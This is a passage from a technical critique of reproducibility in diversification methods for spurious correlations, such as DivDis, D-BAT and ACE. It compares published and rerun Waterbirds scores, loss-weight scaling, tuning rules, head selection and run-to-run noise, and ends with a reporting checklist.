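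Daniels and colleagues do not link to code for ACE or for their reruns of DivDis and D-BAT. They promise to release only the code that trains the measurement predictors for their tampering test, once a venue accepts the paper. Anyone who wants to check the 67.7 score has to rebuild the run from the tables in their appendix.

Using the original code doesn't guarantee the published score either. Benoit and colleagues ran the published code for both methods, and DivDis with the standard ResNet-50 scored 70.5% on Waterbirds-CC, against the published 82.4%. They weren't promoting a method of their own, although they work at EPFL, the Swiss university where D-BAT was developed. Their paper also reports 81.3% for DivDis with ImageNet pretraining, from a separate experiment on how often networks agree. The 11-point gap between these two experiments, both run by one team with the published code, suggests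 that settings and random seeds matter about as much as the implementation.

Reruns of other methods have scored both above and below the published results. When Lee and colleagues re-implemented the gradient penalty, it scored up to 14 points higher or 12 points lower on collages. In the tampering test, Daniels and colleagues got higher scores for the best existing method than originally reported. They suspect that random initialization and the order of the training data caused the difference, and they warn readers against comparing the two sets of numbers directly. Sometimes the published table is wrong, as with JTT's misplaced CelebA scores.

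### What a loss weight means

Copying a weight from a paper works only if both programs scale the loss in the same way. For two heads with mutual information $M$, the DivDis papers and code contain three versions:

- The objective printed by Lee and colleagues adds up all pairs with $i \neq j$. Read literally, it counts the single pair twice and gives $2M$.
- The code in their appendix puts $M$ in a two-by-two grid, sets the other three entries to zero and averages all four, which gives $M/4$.
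- Benoit and colleagues write the loss as an average over pairs, which gives $M$.

A weight of 10 therefore means $20M$, $2.5M$ or $10M$. Daniels and colleagues don't say which version their weight of 6.0 uses. That weight falls within the range of Lee and colleagues' grid under all three versions, so scaling alone probably doesn't explain the low score.

The batch size also matters, because DivDis estimates mutual information from one batch of unlabeled images at a time. Pagliardini and colleagues object that a proper estimate needs all the data or a very large part of it. At the batch size of 64 that Daniels and colleagues used, the average error is small. For two independent, confident heads, the estimate would average about $1/(2\times 64)$, or 0.008, by chance, compared with up to 0.69 for heads that fully agree. But the estimate from a single batch can be much further off, especially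 when one class is rare.

For D-BAT, the weights themselves are far apart.

| Team | Dataset | Network | Penalty weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pagliardini and colleagues | Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 0.0001 |
| Pagliardini and colleagues | Office-Home | ResNet-18 | 0.00001 |
| Pagliardini and colleagues | Camelyon17 | ResNet-50 | 0.000001 |
| Daniels and colleagues | Waterbirds-CC, reused on Waterbirds | ResNet-50 | 0.15 |
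| Daniels and colleagues | CelebA-CC | ResNet-50 | 0.3 |
| Daniels and colleagues | Dominoes with vehicles | ResNet-50 | 0.3 |
| Daniels and colleagues | Dominoes with clothing | ResNet-50 | 0.01 |
| Daniels and colleagues | Two-class MultiNLI | BERT | 0.1 |

Daniels and colleagues write that D-BAT's developers found weights between 0.0001 and 0.01 effective. Their own Waterbirds weight is 15 times the top of that range. (Pagliardini and colleagues did use larger weights too, but mostly for small networks, because a large network can more easily find ways to disagree on the unlabeled images without learning a new feature.)

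A rough calculation shows why 0.15 could do so much damage on ordinary Waterbirds. Take a group that makes up a share $s$ of the source images and a share $t$ of the unlabeled images, and consider the images in it that the first model classifies correctly and with near certainty. If the second model gives the correct label a probability $p$, those images contribute to its loss in proportion to

$$-s\ln p-\alpha\, t\ln(1-p)$$

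where $\alpha$ is the penalty weight. This is lowest at

$$p=\frac{s}{s+\alpha t}$$

When $\alpha$ exceeds $s/t$, $p$ falls below one half and the second model does best by giving the wrong answer. Waterbirds on land are 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.2%) and 133 of the 1,199 unlabeled images (11.1%), so the threshold $s/t$ is about 0.105. For landbirds on water it is about 0.099. The two matched groups have thresholds near 2.

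With a weight of 0.15, the second model keeps the right answer on matched images but learns to misclassify mismatched birds that the first model already gets right. With the published weight of 0.0001, $p$ is 0.999 and no predictions flip. Daniels and colleagues tuned the 0.15 on Waterbirds-CC, where the training set has no mismatched images and no labels for the penalty to override. The harm would come from using this weight on the ordinary dataset.

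The calculation assumes that the network can fit each group separately and that each part of the loss is an average over its own batch. The formula that Pagliardini and colleagues print divides both parts by the number of source images, which would cut the effective weight on Waterbirds to a quarter. A weight of 0.15 would then act like 0.04 and stay under the threshold. Their pseudo-code, which draws one source image and one unlabeled image per step, applies the weight in full. (The pseudo-code for more than two classes has a slip of its own. It divides by $m-1$, which is zero for the second model, and presumably should divide by $m$.)

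### The dispute over tuning

Lee and colleagues claim that held-out source accuracy is enough to tune DivDis. Their main evidence is the 16 combinations of weights in the first table, for which source and target accuracy rose and fell together. Daniels and colleagues expected source data to be a poor guide under complete correlation and tested this on five completely correlated datasets, with three seeds each. Loss on held-out source data was roughly uncorrelated with test error for DivDis, strongly positively correlated for D-BAT, and negatively correlated for ACE.

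Both findings can be right. Let $c$ be the share of source images on which the shortcut and the core feature disagree, $M$ the accuracy on matched images and $m$ the accuracy on mismatched ones. Then

$$\text{source accuracy}=(1-c)\,M+c\,m$$

Suppose a better choice of weights raises $m$ from 60% to 85% without changing $M$. Source accuracy then rises by 1.25 points on ordinary Waterbirds, where $c$ is 0.05, but stays the same under complete correlation, where $c$ is zero.

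Even 1.25 points is hard to detect, because sampling error alone is about 0.6 points with 1,200 held-out source images and an accuracy near 96%. The standard Waterbirds validation set can't be used as held-out source data because its backgrounds are balanced, so the images must come from the training set. Holding out 1,000 training images would remove about 12 of the 56 waterbirds on land.

The range of weights that Lee and colleagues searched, a factor of 1,000 for each weight, probably also contributed to their result. A weight that stops the heads from fitting the labels lowers both source and target accuracy. That failure can be visible in source data even under complete correlation, which may be why source loss worked for D-BAT.

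The two teams also measured different quantities. Lee and colleagues compared accuracies for the intended feature, and Daniels and colleagues compared a loss with the error on both features.

Daniels and colleagues tune on the total validation loss instead of source accuracy. This loss is the source loss plus the disagreement loss on held-out unlabeled images, which always has a weight of 1, whatever weight the training used. Computing it requires no target labels, and its correlation with ACE's test accuracy was almost perfect. For DivDis and D-BAT, the strength of the correlation depended on the mix rate, and they concede that the tuning rule is less principled for those two methods.

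Selecting by total validation loss should suit DivDis but not D-BAT on Waterbirds, where the mix rate is 0.5. If two correct heads each assign 95% probability to their answers, D-BAT's penalty is 2.35 on every image where they agree and 0.10 where they disagree, so even a perfect solution has an average penalty of 1.23. Daniels and colleagues found that this rule gave extremely poor D-BAT results on ordinary Waterbirds, so they selected the D-BAT model by source accuracy instead. But they kept the weight of 0.15, which they had chosen by total validation loss.

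The three DivDis scores on ordinary Waterbirds therefore rely on different amounts of information: group labels for the 85.6, class labels on target data for the 81.0, and no target labels for the 67.7. Lee and colleagues don't report a test score for the settings that source accuracy alone would have picked. Their claim about tuning depends on that score, which is the one to compare with 67.7.

### Choosing the head with labels or with the test set

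Lee and colleagues prove a bound for random labels under which 36 are enough to choose between two heads that are 50 points apart, with at most a 5% risk of choosing the worse one. The bound follows from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent results strays far from its true value. With $m$ labels, a head's measured error is off by more than half the gap with a probability of at most $2e^{-m/8}$. If neither head is off by that much, the better one has the lower measured error. The chance of choosing the worse head is therefore at most $4e^{-m/8}$, which falls to 5% at $m = 8\ln 80 \approx 35.06$.

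The published DivDis scores come from choosing a head with only 16 labels, taken from the images where the heads disagree most. If the better head is right on 85% of these images, a majority vote over 16 of them picks the wrong head less than once in 1,000 runs. If it is right on only 60%, the vote picks the wrong head about one time in five. So 16 labels are reliable only when training has separated the features.

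Daniels and colleagues use labeled test data to match heads to features, and Benoit and colleagues assume an oracle that always picks the best head. Both are reasonable ways to study the diversify stage on its own, but they remove any risk of picking the wrong head. Picking whichever of two equally good heads scores higher on the test set also inflates the score slightly, by less than a point on Waterbirds. An oracle should therefore have made the rerun of DivDis score higher than the published run, if it changed anything, so head selection can't explain why the rerun scored lower.

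D-BAT's first model is an ordinary ERM model, so an oracle that kept the better bird classifier should score about as well as ERM. Oddly, D-BAT's worst-group accuracy is 18 points below ERM's. Perhaps the matching gave each head a different feature and assigned the ERM model to the background. Or the first model may have been worse than the ERM baseline, since each D-BAT model trained for half the epochs. The caption of the results table should explain the matching, but its sentence about test data breaks off halfway.

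### How much is noise

A worst-group score varies by chance because the test set is a sample, and because each training run starts from different random weights and processes the data in a different order.

The two waterbird groups in the usual Waterbirds test set have 642 images each. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 82%, the standard error of a score on 642 images is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.82\times 0.18}{642}}\approx 0.015$$

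or 1.5 points. This error also largely cancels when two papers use the same test images, because a hard set of images is hard for both.

The spread between runs is several times larger, at 8.1 points for DivDis, 10.2 for ERM and 23.4 for D-BAT in the rerun. Three D-BAT runs scoring 20%, 20% and 60% would give nearly the published mean and spread, so possibly no run scored near the mean of 33.1%.

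If the 67.7 ± 8.1 is a mean and standard deviation over three runs, as in the paper's plots, the standard error of the mean is $8.1/\sqrt{3}$, or 4.7 points. With only three runs, a 95% confidence interval extends 4.3 standard errors to each side, from about 48% to 88%, which includes both published scores. The rerun is evidence that DivDis can do worse than Lee and colleagues reported, but three runs are too few to show that their figure was wrong. They reported no spread, so their figure could also come from a lucky run.

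A spread estimated from three runs is unreliable. When Benoit and colleagues trained DivDis on Waterbirds-CC with the same network and two, three, four and five heads, the standard deviations over three seeds were 10.3, 6.0, 8.3 and 0.9 points. Adding a fifth head is unlikely to have made training that much more stable. The 1.9-point spread that Lee and colleagues report for their 82.4% on Waterbirds-CC may also be small by chance.

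To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of $d$ points between two methods, each with a standard deviation of $\sigma$, one needs roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

runs per method. With a standard deviation of 8.1, that is about 11 runs for a difference of 10 points and 42 for a difference of 5. The 3-point gap between ACE and DivDis on ordinary Waterbirds is far below what three runs could resolve.

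### What a report must state

- The number of images in each group of the training, unlabeled and test sets, and whether any images serve in two roles.
- The loss weights of the reported run, with the exact formula they multiply and the batch sizes.
- Every label used for tuning, the measure that picked the settings, and how many settings competed.
- How the head was chosen, with the scores of all heads.
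- The network, its pretraining, the optimizer and the number of training steps.
- The score of every run, and not just a mean with an undefined ±.
- An ERM score from the same code and set-up.
- The version of the code, with the command that produced each number.
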